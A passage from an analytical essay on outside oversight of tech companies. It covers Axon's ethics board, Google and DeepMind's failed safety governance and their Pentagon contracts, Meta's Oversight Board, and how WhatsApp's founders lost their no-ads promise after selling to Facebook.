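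Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time it had also broken its promise to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who left had supported it. That suggests they objected to Smith bypassing the board as well as to the drone itself.

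*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (MPR News, 2022) reported that Smith halted the project as the board members left. The 8–4 vote had not stopped the drone, but the resignations and the bad press that came with them did. Axon had only paused it, though. In April 2023 the company was again describing weapons on robots as an early concept worth exploring, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. By that September it still had no Taser drone for sale. A spokesman said that interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drone could save officers and the public, but he did not say whether any school had asked for one.

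### A quieter council, and face recognition again

Axon announced a replacement in September 2022, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its American and British members include academics, a lawyer, and people who have been to prison or lost a child to gun violence. The civil-rights groups had asked for people like these in 2018, so the council improved on the old board in this respect.

Axon's council also seems weaker than the old board in other ways. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it when The Markup looked into it in 2023. At that time, the council's website had no public reports or operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's site. The company has since offered a year-end report for 2023. Axon says in *Our commitment to responsible innovation* that the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products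 per year". The old board could not review everything either, but it chose its own priorities and published its disagreements.

On December 2, 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. Up to 50 officers would wear the cameras, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The cameras looked for about 7,000 people, 6,341 whom the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape and 724 wanted on serious warrants. Staff checked matches later at the station, and officers received no alerts on the street, according to Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

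Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that facial recognition had become much more accurate and that only a field trial could show which safeguards it needed. He described Axon's trial as research and said the company was proceeding with "insights from" its council, but he did not say whether the council had recommended the trial.

In 2019 the members of the old board had said that police should not use face recognition until it worked equally well across races. Axon admitted in 2025 that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The members had also wanted public debate before any police force adopted the technology, yet Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. Friedman said he did not object to running a pilot,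 but wanted Axon to publish its test results.

Smith is right that laboratory tests can't show how a camera performs on a dark street in winter. But he could have run the same trial, published the results and had an independent board watch it.

The police had planned to finish the trial by the end of December, but in April 2026 Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described them as testing the cameras. Kate Robertson, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance, called the program probably the riskiest of its kind she had seen in Canada. In October Axon (2026) announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon did not list face recognition among its features, but said the extra power would also run AI tools it has yet to develop.

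The restriction on face matching therefore lasted about six and a half years, even though nobody had to follow the board's advice and most of the board had left before the halfway point. It may have lasted that long because Smith agreed with it, and it weakened when he decided the technology had improved.

### Two bodies that Google closed

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

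Google wanted a council with a range of political views, which is reasonable for a group that advises on products used by billions of people. But Google chose all the members and gave them no power, so employees had little to judge the council by except who was on it.

The panel that reviewed DeepMind Health lasted longer and did much more. DeepMind, which Google owned by then, was building Streams, an app to warn hospital staff about patients with kidney injuries. The Royal Free, a London hospital group, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine public figures to examine its health work and publish an annual report. Julian Huppert, a scientist and former member of Parliament, led the panel.

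The reviewers were willing to criticize DeepMind, which had appointed them. In 2017 they found that the original data agreement with the hospital had been unclear, and that DeepMind should have involved patients earlier. In 2018 they warned that DeepMind Health might gain too much monopoly power, and asked how independent it was of Google's parent company, Alphabet. That November Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. The reviewers had no say in the decision, and their panel came to an end.

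### Do outsiders join for their own reputations?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin distrusted outside boards. Sebastian Mallaby reports in his history of DeepMind that Brin thought outsiders would use a board seat to build their own reputations. DeepMind had tried a safety board with outside members, and it met in 2015.

The published reports mostly don't fit Brin's view, which presumably implies that members would attack the company early and often to get the most attention. Axon's board spent pages on meeting schedules and a checklist for engineers. It praised the company for keeping its promises and blamed the late briefings on "the ordinary scramble" of setting up a new body. DeepMind's reviewers criticized the company more sharply, but they wrote about contracts, data security and business models, subjects that rarely bring anyone fame. Google's council published nothing, and joining it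 probably hurt its members' reputations more than it helped them.

Reports can't reveal private motives, and a member can also gain standing by seeming moderate and well connected. The resignations at Axon drew far more attention than the checklist had, but the members had waited four years and lost their access by leaving, which suggests that they weren't seeking publicity.

Brin's objection also overlooks why the members' reputations are useful. A company appoints respected outsiders partly to gain credibility, and an advisory board has little leverage besides that credibility. Its members can embarrass the company by publishing their objections, and embarrass it more by quitting. Either can delay the company by months or years, during which a legislature might act. But members can quit only once, and the company chooses their replacements. When Axon returned to face recognition, Friedman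 had to ask through a reporter for test results that his board could once have requested directly. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned with him, told The Markup that ethics is good, "but law needs to be a backstop."

### Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave an outside Oversight Board the power to overrule it on individual posts. The board began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. Meta pays for the board through a trust so that the company can't cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes.

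| | Who chose the members | What it published | Did its decisions bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon, later with the board | Reports and a resignation letter | No |
| Google's council (2019) | Google | Nothing | No |
| DeepMind Health panel (2016–2018) | DeepMind | Two annual reports | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta and the first co-chairs, later with the board | Its rulings and advice | Only on individual posts |

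A case from Cambodia shows how narrow this power is. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up. In June the board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend his accounts, which the board could only recommend.

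The board also decides very few cases, about 50 out of roughly 400,000 appeals in 2023. Its rulings can affect other posts with the same content, and Meta must reply publicly to the board's recommendations and has adopted many of them. But Meta still writes the rules. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking program. In April the board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and had not shown whether it had first studied the risks to human rights.

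Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through super-voting shares, could give up the final decision on individual posts because hardly any of them affects the company's revenue. A board that could stop Axon's drone or delay an AI model would be making decisions that involve far more money. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release, but its members are directors, who have legal powers that outside advisers lack.

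## DeepMind's bargain with Google

When DeepMind's founders sold their London AI lab to Google in January 2014, they secured promises that Google would keep the lab's technology out of military and intelligence work and that a board would oversee its safety. For years afterward they tried unsuccessfully to win enough independence to enforce such promises themselves. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which DeepMind builds, for any lawful purpose.

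### What the founders obtained in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had the most bargaining power before they sold DeepMind to Google. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in the magazine 1843, reported that Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by making computer games. Google could offer far more money and computing power, and it paid $600 million for the company.

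According to Hassabis, the sale agreement barred Google from using any of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes." The quotation comes from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Turner, a researcher who left DeepMind in June 2026. The promise was broad enough to rule out software that schedules an army's truck repairs as well as software that picks targets.

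The founders also got their safety board, at least on paper. In 2014, 9to5Google quoted a magazine profile reporting that Hassabis was setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. He and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to one of Hodson's unnamed sources, it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Another source said all three founders sat on the panel.

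This agreement applied only to AGI, "whenever it may be created" in Hodson's words, so Google presumably controlled everything DeepMind built before then. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI, so Google could have argued for years that DeepMind had not built it yet.

Both promises were hard to enforce. After the sale, Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and the founders worked for Google. If Google broke either promise, the people most likely to object would have to sue their own employer.

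### A safety board that met once

Sebastian Mallaby covers the next six years in an excerpt from his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The safety board held its only meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, helped found OpenAI four months after the meeting, and it became one of DeepMind's main competitors.

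Google would understandably not want to show its research plans to such a group again. But conflicts of interest were hard to avoid, because in 2015 most outsiders who knew enough about advanced AI to oversee DeepMind had a stake in the field or might soon acquire one.

Suleyman had pushed Google harder for the board than DeepMind's other leaders, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. After the failure, he and Hassabis chose to try to change who controlled DeepMind rather than trust Google.

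It is unclear how the board that met at SpaceX was related to the panel in the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. In 2019, Hodson's sources still described that panel as a real legal protection, though nobody had published its members' names. If the two were the same body, it formally kept its powers for years after it had stopped meeting.

### Nine seats and a first term sheet

In the same month as the failed meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This gave the founders a chance to ask for DeepMind to become one of them too.

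The founders proposed a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, so neither side would have a majority. If decisions took five votes, DeepMind's directors could block a military contract by winning over two of the independents, and Alphabet's could approve one in the same way. Whoever chose the independents would therefore hold most of the power.

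By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, which outlines a deal before lawyers write the contract and usually doesn't bind anyone to complete it. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic to the founders. He once said that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected. Google thought AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses to let DeepMind go, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026). That was a reasonable view for a chief executive. DeepMind's success also weakened its founders' position, because every breakthrough made the lab more valuable to Google.

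Google had the stronger position because it owned DeepMind. The founders needed Google's agreement to change anything, and Google could keep full control by letting the talks drag on.

### The plan to leave

The founders then planned to raise $5 billion and leave Google. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of that.

The $5 billion was a large sum for a research lab at the time. DeepMind lost £282 million (about $365 million) in 2017, so the money would have covered losses of that size for more than 13 years. In practice it would have covered fewer, because an independent DeepMind would have had to replace Google's computing power and might have stopped receiving the £54 million that other Alphabet companies paid it that year.

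However much money DeepMind's founders raised, they could not buy the company unless Google agreed to sell it. They could have left and started again, but Google would have kept the company, its code and its patents, and the founders would have needed most of their researchers to join them.

Staff were therefore the founders' best source of leverage. Hodson reported that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google did not want them to end up at Facebook or Apple. But the threat of staff leaving worked only if many of them would go. DeepMind paid very well, the work was interesting, and hardly anyone left. Hodson counted three AI engineers who had departed in the first months of 2019.

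Employment terms also helped Google keep the founders. Part of their proceeds from the sale was an "earn-out", which they would receive only if they stayed long enough. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' earn-outs back by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. The delay may not have mattered much to him, since by most accounts he valued money mainly as a way to fund research. But it gave less single-minded colleagues a good reason to wait.

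DeepMind also never found a big source of income outside Google. It explored using AI for financial trading and held early talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, but eventually dropped the project.

### A company without shareholders

The most ambitious plan was to turn DeepMind into what the founders called a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has no shares. Its members hold the votes and promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails.

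This design would have removed the most common way for founders to lose control, since investors could not have diluted their votes or bought the company. But without shares to sell, DeepMind would have needed money from a donor or a very patient customer.

Google was to provide that money. Under a second term sheet, in 2018, DeepMind would have received $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about four times its 2017 loss.

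The talks ended without an agreement in 2021, according to 新智元. Before then, Google had shown how much power it already had. When it took over the DeepMind Health team in 2018, the team's hospital partners received three days' notice. Page, the founders' main ally at the top, handed leadership of Alphabet to Pichai in December 2019.

The 2018 deal might have protected the promise about military work for a while, because an independent board could have refused to license DeepMind's technology for that purpose. But $15 billion would not have lasted long once the race to build chatbots began. In November 2026, investors put more than $81 billion into Anthropic's stock-market listing alone. By the mid-2020s DeepMind would probably have needed another large investor, most likely Google, which could have asked for new terms.

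### How the ban on military work shrank

While these talks were going on, Google employees won a restriction that covered the whole company. According to The Next Web, about 4,000 of them signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI Principles.

Google promised in the principles not to "design or deploy AI" for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The same year, Hassabis, Google scientist Jeff Dean and others signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

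The principles covered much more technology than DeepMind's sale terms had, but forbade much less. Google could still sell translation software or a system for managing supplies to an army. Google had also adopted the principles on its own and could change them the same way.

| | What it covered | Weapons | Surveillance | Other military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 sale terms | DeepMind's technology | Forbidden | Forbidden for intelligence agencies | Forbidden |
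| 2018 AI Principles | All of Google's AI | Forbidden if mainly meant to injure | Forbidden if it broke international norms | Allowed |
| 2025 AI Principles | All of Google's AI | No specific ban | No specific ban | Allowed |
| April 2026 contract | Gemini on classified networks | "Should not" be autonomous without human oversight | "Should not" be mass surveillance at home | Allowed if lawful |

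It is unclear when the 2014 promise lapsed, or whether anyone formally canceled it. A merger probably made it impossible to keep. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the new unit built Gemini. A ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would then have barred every military from using Google's most important AI product. By 2024 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). That year DeepMind staff wrote a letter asking Google to end military access to their work. Three months later they had received no substantive answer.

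### Why Hassabis said the principles had to change

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis, who had asked for the original promise, co-wrote the announcement that ended what remained of it.

Hassabis gave two reasons for the change that month, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). The first was that AI was becoming a commodity, because many companies now had powerful language models, including Chinese companies and groups that gave their models away. The second was that the world had become more dangerous, and he thought Google had a duty to help defend democracies. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but that some countries were building them.

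The first reason resembles the argument for shipping a risky product once a rival has it. If an army can download a fairly good model for free, Google prevents little harm by refusing to sell it a slightly better one. This is a fair point about ordinary uses, such as summarizing reports, but it is weaker for the most advanced models. Only a few companies could make those, and the Pentagon wanted to hire those companies.

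Hassabis's examples also did not require Google to drop its promise about weapons. They support the work he wanted Google to do on defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the 2018 principles had not banned that work. A program that finds security holes in a hospital's computers, for example, is not a weapon meant to injure people.

Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 contract for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, arguing that Google had always weighed benefits against the risk of harm. That is hard to accept, because Google had replaced a rule that some products were off limits with a promise to think carefully about each one. Hassabis may well have believed that careful judgment would lead to the same decisions, but employees could no longer point to a rule if it didn't.

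### The classified contract of April 2026

In April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, to allow classified work, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The military uses classified networks for tasks such as planning missions and choosing targets. The amended contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on these networks for "any lawful government purpose", the kind of clause that Anthropic had refused to sign two months earlier.

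The Information first reported the terms, citing an unnamed source. The contract addresses both uses that worried Anthropic. Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and must help change the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

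"Should not" expresses a wish, and lawyers who want to create a duty normally write "shall not". The phrase about human oversight would also permit an autonomous weapon with "appropriate" oversight, and the Pentagon would presumably decide what counts as appropriate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that under these terms the government could do whatever it wanted as long as it was lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

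OpenAI seems to have kept somewhat more control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, also gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

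More than 560 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that news of the signing came out hours later. Google said it was "proud" to be part of a group of companies supporting national security. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number collected against Project Maven in 2018.

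Employees had lost some power in the meantime. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so protests were harder to organize. Layoffs across the industry had also made people more careful. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. In May some London staff began trying to form a union, and Google declined to recognize it voluntarily.

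Google could easily have afforded to lose the contract. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so even if Google had received the full $200 million in a single year, it would have been less than 0.1% of that. Anthropic had much less revenue and had turned down a larger share of it. The size of the contract therefore can't explain why Google signed.

Fear of punishment is a better explanation. Google had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and many of those contractors buy Google's cloud computing and office software. OpenAI and Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would still have had other suppliers if Google refused. But Google's leaders may simply have wanted the work, since they had removed their own ban a year before the Pentagon threatened anyone.

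It is unclear whether Hassabis argued against the terms. He passed a researcher's proposal for stricter terms to Google's policy staff, who never sent a final answer. He has said that a seat at the table lets him help decide safety questions, but this decision seems to have belonged to Pichai and the people who run Google's government business.

### The drone contest Google left

Google did turn down some military work that year. The Pentagon was offering $100 million in a contest to build technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left," into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google's entry was among those that advanced, but on February 11, 2026, the company told the government it was withdrawing.

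Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson also said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective.

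This is decent evidence that Google's reviewers could still stop a project after the 2025 rewrite, though the review may not have caused the decision. The official explanation is only weak evidence against it, since a company that hopes to win other Pentagon contracts has good reason not to call one of them unethical. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal while it was fighting with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, so entering the contest was not a sign of unusual recklessness.

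The April contract makes this kind of refusal less useful. Google can still decline to build a special product for drones, but it can't veto a lawful military operation that uses Gemini. An officer might use a general-purpose model for part of the same job, though a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone itself. An ethics review works best on projects that a company designs for one purpose, and Gemini can do thousands of things that nobody reviewed separately.

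### Suleyman leaves and Hassabis rises

Suleyman, the DeepMind leader who pushed hardest for outside oversight, lost his position there before the talks on independence ended, apparently for reasons that had little to do with oversight. He went on leave in 2019 after employees complained about how he managed them, and he later apologized for driving people too hard. He moved to a job at Google, left in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company, with Hoffman. In 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff and put him in charge of its consumer AI products.

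But Hassabis gained power when DeepMind lost its independence. OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google, and Pichai wanted one team to respond. In April 2023, Hassabis told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that they would merge with Google Brain. He became chief executive of the combined lab, with far more researchers and computing power. Around that time he told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

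This was a sensible trade for a founder who wanted to influence how AI was built, since an independent DeepMind might have kept its rules and fallen behind. But Hassabis's new power came from his job, which Pichai could change. Hassabis had no shares in DeepMind to vote and no independent directors to appeal to, because the talks that might have given him some protection had failed two years earlier.

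Pichai began moving some of that authority in June 2025. He gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second title as Google's chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai in the new role and to Hassabis in the old one, and move from London to California.

### From chief executive to chairman

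On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody received the title of chief executive.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote to his staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two of them had long been discussing such a role, and told the lab that it had to "accelerate all this work".

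Reporters found less flattering reasons. Google had promised to release its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in June, and by August it had missed three deadlines. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers blamed Google for neglecting AI that writes code while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. In one week in June, Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, to Anthropic.

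Some employees complained to Nolan that they rarely saw Hassabis, and one said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for a while. Google disputed much of this, saying that he was present in the office, that his new role was larger and that power was not shifting to California. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* pointed out that Google did not blame the change on model delays either.

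The Information argued that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. That fits the 2025 promotion and suggests that Hassabis had lost some control over Gemini well before he lost the title.

Nothing in these accounts shows that Google moved Hassabis because of his views on safety. He had publicly defended the company's new principles and was still chief executive when Google signed the Pentagon contract, so he had given Pichai little reason to remove him on those grounds. In July he had called for an American standards body to govern the leading AI labs, as *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes, but Pichai praised his work on the future of AGI and gave him more time for it. The Pentagon contract may have contributed indirectly by lowering morale, but the employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures mostly to rivals' offers,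 frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich when OpenAI or Anthropic went public.

As chairman, Hassabis advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on strategy. He can still argue for holding back a model, but Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini and answers to Pichai.

Jeff Dean left Google on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will use AI for scientific research. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Google is investing in the company and will supply its cloud computing. Dean said that outside Google he might be able to make decisions that were not the best financially. Hassabis and Suleyman had spent years asking for a separate company with Google's money and a purpose beyond profit. Google could give Dean one without giving up much, because it did not depend on his start-up for Gemini.

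## Promises written into a sale: WhatsApp and Ben and Jerry's

Founders who sell a company give up their votes, but before signing they can ask the buyer to promise not to do certain things with it. DeepMind's founders got a promise about military work that nobody outside Google could easily enforce. The founders of WhatsApp and the directors of Ben & Jerry's negotiated more detailed protections, but in both cases the new owner eventually did what they had hoped to prevent.

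### Who can enforce a promise after the sale

Founders who stay on after a sale often receive part of their pay in shares that vest, meaning they get the shares in installments for as long as they keep working there. A founder's contract can make all the remaining shares vest at once if the buyer breaks a condition, such as a ban on advertising. She can then quit without losing those shares. If the buyer refuses to hand them over, she can sue in her own name because the promise is part of her employment terms.

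A sale contract can also reserve some decisions for someone other than the buyer, often an independent board whose members the buyer agrees not to choose or dismiss. These powers are harder to enforce than a payment. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it, and after the sale the buyer owns the company it made the promise to. That company would have to sue its own owner, under a chief executive the owner probably hired. Lawyers can avoid this problem by naming other people who may sue, but they have to do so for each promise.

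A seller can instead keep the brand or the patents in a separate company and license them to the buyer on conditions. If the buyer breaks a condition, the seller can end the license. This is probably the strongest protection, but few buyers will pay full price for a business whose name they could lose.

Even a founder with a clear right to sue needs a remedy that a judge can grant. If the buyer has already paid her in full, she will struggle to show that advertisements in an app cost her money. A well-drafted contract therefore sets in advance the sum the buyer owes for breaking a promise, or lets a judge order the buyer to stop breaking it.

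### WhatsApp sells to an advertising company

Jan Koum and Brian Acton became friends at Yahoo, where they came to dislike advertising. They launched WhatsApp in 2009 and charged users about $1 a year after a free first year. Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!", according to *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In a 2012 post that Gruber (2025) quotes, Koum argued that companies that sell ads have many of their engineers collect and analyze personal data.

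Mark Zuckerberg tried to buy WhatsApp for Facebook in 2012, and Koum turned him down. The two became friends, and in February 2014 the founders agreed to sell for $19 billion, though WhatsApp earned only about $20 million a year (Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation in the news*). A rise in Facebook's share price lifted the total to about $22 billion by the time the sale closed in October. Acton later said that he had to consider the investors, that he held only a minority stake, and that he "didn't have the full clout to say no" (Fortune, 2019).

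Facebook (2014) announced that WhatsApp would "continue to operate independently", and Zuckerberg promised to keep it free of ads. When a privacy group asked regulators to block the sale, Koum answered that the partnership would "not compromise the vision" behind the app, according to EPIC (2014). He wrote on the WhatsApp blog that the company did not ask for users' names or email addresses.

The price made these promises hard to keep. A billion users paying $1 a year would bring in $1 billion before costs, about 4.5% of what Facebook had paid. Facebook could hardly justify the purchase to its shareholders without another source of income.

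### A clause that paid the founders nothing

Koum and Acton had Zuckerberg's word, and their contracts also let them leave and collect their unvested shares early if Facebook imposed "additional monetization initiatives", such as ads.

Facebook's *Form 8-K* (2014), a notice to investors, reports that Koum and his affiliated entities received 76.4 million Facebook shares and about $1.97 billion in cash at closing. None of this depended on whether WhatsApp carried ads. He would receive another 24.9 million shares in installments until November 2018, or all at once if he left for "good reason". The shares he received at closing, about three-quarters of his total, therefore gave him no leverage over Facebook.

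The rest gave him less than it seems. Facebook would have owed him the same shares by November 2018 if he had stayed, so by breaking the promise it would mainly have lost his remaining work. The number of shares at stake also fell with each installment, and after the last one Facebook could introduce ads without triggering any payment. The clause also applied only if the founders still worked there when the new plans took effect, according to Newser, so Facebook could spend years preparing to sell ads without paying anyone.

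WhatsApp dropped its annual fee in January 2016, saying the fee slowed its growth in poorer countries. That August it began sharing users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook. During the regulatory review of the sale, the founders had told the European Union that the companies had no plans to merge their data. Acton later learned that Facebook already had such plans, according to Privacy International's *WhatsApp founder deletes Facebook and tries to atone*. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook $122 million, about half a percent of the purchase price, for misleading it, but let the merger stand. Facebook said its errors were unintentional.

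Zuckerberg and his chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, kept pressing for more revenue. Acton suggested giving users a number of free messages and charging a little for each one after that. Sandberg said the plan wouldn't scale, and Acton replied that she meant it wouldn't make as much money.

Acton resigned in September 2017 and tried to use the clause. He told Forbes the next year that Facebook's lawyers had rejected his claim because WhatsApp had explored ways of making money but had not put them into effect. He gave up the claim, along with shares worth $850 million to $900 million.

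Koum announced his own departure in April 2018 after clashes over personal data and encryption, according to ITPro's *WhatsApp's Jan Koum cuts ties with Facebook*. Fortune (2018) calculated that he still had 5.8 million shares to collect, worth nearly $1 billion. He reportedly lost only about $400 million of that, roughly the value of the final installment, so he presumably stayed employed long enough to collect the others.

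Together the two founders gave up about $1.3 billion, according to Axios' *Privacy concerns caused WhatsApp founders to leave Facebook* (2018). They had negotiated the clause so they could leave over ads without losing their shares. Because they left before any ads appeared, Facebook kept the shares and no longer had to argue with the founders.

### Ads arrive, and encryption stays

Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, introduced ads to WhatsApp on June 16, 2025. They appear in the Updates tab, which about 1.5 billion people use each day, and not among private chats. Meta argued that nothing changes for people who only message their friends and family. The privacy group noyb objected in *WhatsApp is getting ads using personal data from Instagram and Facebook* that Meta was using data from its other apps to choose the ads.

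The ban on ads had lasted more than ten years under Facebook, including about seven after both founders had left. Their clause can't explain why it lasted beyond November 2018, when there was no money left to be paid under it. Meta may have feared losing users. When WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy in early 2021, downloads of a rival app, Signal, jumped from 246,000 in one week to more than 8.5 million in the next, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD. Meta had also begun charging businesses to message their customers, which gave it some income without ads.

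WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption has lasted too. The sender's phone scrambles each message with a key that only the phones in the conversation hold, so WhatsApp can't read the messages its servers pass on. WhatsApp finished adding encryption for all users in April 2016, a year and a half after the sale closed, so this was a product decision made under Facebook's ownership, not a condition of the sale.

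A limit built into a product may last longer than one kept as a policy. WhatsApp only had to change its terms and some server software to start sharing phone numbers. To remove encryption, it would have to change the app on billions of phones while security researchers watched, and then explain why it wanted to read people's messages.

But Facebook also had less reason to remove encryption. It can sell ads in the Updates tab without reading messages, and it can still learn a lot from who contacts whom and when. It extended end-to-end encryption to its own Messenger app in 2023, so Zuckerberg apparently saw some advantage in it. WhatsApp was also designed to collect very little data, yet that changed within two years of the sale. An engineer can always add a new data field. Building a limit into the product seems to help most when removing it would be conspicuous and bring in little money.

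### Acton starts again with Signal

In 2018 Acton and the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike set up a nonprofit, the Signal Foundation, with $50 million from Acton. Its messaging app, Signal, has no ads and stores almost nothing about its users. Marlinspike and his colleagues had also designed the encryption that WhatsApp uses, and it protects far more people there than on Signal.

The foundation has no shareholders, so no investor can demand a return or sell it to an advertising company. But it still needs money to operate. Signal put its 2023 costs at about $33 million, including $14 million for servers, bandwidth, text messages to confirm new users' numbers, and similar services. It expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025. It relies on donations and on Acton, whose interest-free loans had passed $100 million by the end of 2018. In 2025 it also began selling its first paid feature,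 extra storage for backups, for about $2 a month.

Acton's money gave Signal years to find enough donors, but it hasn't shown that donations could support an app of WhatsApp's size. Before tax, the shares he gave up by leaving Facebook early would have covered Signal's costs for about 17 years at $50 million a year. He has had much more say at Signal, where he served as interim chief executive in 2022, than in his last years at WhatsApp.

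### The board that Unilever agreed not to choose

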